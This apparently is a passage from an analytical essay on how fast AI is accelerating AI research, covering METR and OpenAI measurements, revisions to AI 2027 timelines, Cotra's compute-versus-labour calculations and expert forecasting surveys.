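Uncertainty about the target now makes a difference of only four months. The present speed-up from AI matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR experiment found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the figure rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the surveys aren't quite comparable because the first figure is a median for heavy users and the second is a geometric mean.

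The team also extrapolated task length and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking, but it is less so because the methods were not independent, since the same people chose the parameters for each. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

In 2025, Lifland added time for unknown flaws in the model. He was glad he did, and he still does it. A third forecaster lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The team also slowed down the later stages, because a developer who finds a better algorithm has to train a new model before benefiting from it. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a milestone that comes late because governments slowed companies down won't prove the forecasters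 wrong.

Another check is to compare the original scenario with events. If events continue at about 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder will arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The scenario correctly predicted that AI would be automating much of the coding by early 2026, but wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would by now have merged the country's AI projects into one.

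### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that before June the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and this rose to $2,400 by the autumn.

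Agents that run for longer don't necessarily get more done, so OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often they succeed. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Results depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

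Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. In March, delegating a task saved 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.19 hours on average. In October it saved 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.88 hours, more than four times as much. Gradual improvement in agents can turn a marginal tool into a useful one within months.

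These rates are hard to compare over time, however, because researchers choose what to delegate. The rates understate improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks suit agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every participant the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group took 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot with one clearly scored task, and it compared the two models with each other, not with working unaided.

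Faster work on particular tasks doesn't establish that models as a whole are improving faster. METR studied this question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

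The published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less specialised in benchmarks than its rivals'.

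METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

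The published scores of released models would also fit a one-time jump. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was back on the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that unreleased models rule out a single step followed by the old pace. The case for a lasting change of pace therefore depends on models the public cannot test.

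### Compute, experiments and judgement

The main objection to large speed-ups is that research needs more than coding. Suppose a project has ten parts that each take a day, and AI makes nine of them ten times faster. The project then takes 1.9 days instead of ten, which is 5.3 times faster, and more than half of that time goes to the part AI did not change. Even if the other nine parts took no time at all, the project would be only ten times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in its own work.

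For this reason, the amount of code a company writes is a poor guide to its research progress. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, a reader pointed out that if half of the work isn't coding and nothing can replace that half, even instant coding can at most double the output. A company whose code output much more than doubles either has found ways around its bottleneck or is writing a lot of code that adds little to its research.

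Computing power is another limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates the increase in research labour implied by METR's finding. Suppose that growth in compute and better algorithms each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute grows as before and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding those algorithms, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its rate takes nine times the labour.

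Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so each new improvement takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. All these figures depend on the assumed formula, and she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The same formula implies that further gains will require disproportionately more labour. A hundred times the original labour would make algorithms improve ten times as fast and total progress 5.5 times as fast, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. If labour could not substitute for experiments at all, progress would stop accelerating once computing power ran short.

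Judgement may be harder to automate than coding. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what agents write. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. However, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts' research judgement on problems with checkable answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this part of its analysis is among the material Anthropic removed.

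### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters did not expect AI research to speed up this soon. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses in its model, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey designed around the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of these problems, matching the median forecast for 2030. That set had only 15 problems, and earlier models had together already solved three of them, so the gain was smaller than it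 looks.

Experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar answers, and where they differed, experts usually expected more progress. The differences within each group were larger than those between the groups. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the same benchmark by 2030. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion, and superforecasters put this a year later. These answers imply that AI will replace a great deal of labour, but they don't imply the sudden transformation that *AI 2027* describes.

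### A faster pace without a clear milestone

Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably the main cause, but it is much less clear that a milestone caused the change. METR estimates that the faster period began in October 2025. Almost a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

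Anthropic's own milestone, which Cotra believes it has already passed, is that progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and that AI is plausibly the reason. Because this milestone is defined by a change of pace, it can't also explain that change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's models might have crossed a related early-warning threshold by July, which shows how hard it is to date such a milestone even with access to internal data.

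The evidence fits a gradual feedback loop better than a series of jumps. Slightly better agents save researchers slightly more time, which they use to build the next agents. The AI Futures Project's new model already treats the speed-up as continuous, with the automated coder as one point along the way. A forecaster who assumed a constant pace until that milestone would have missed the acceleration of 2026.

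One year of data from one company cannot show whether the faster pace will last. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, could be a better test of whether a milestone changes the pace, but only if the company defines the goal in advance and publishes the same measures of progress for several years before and after it is reached.
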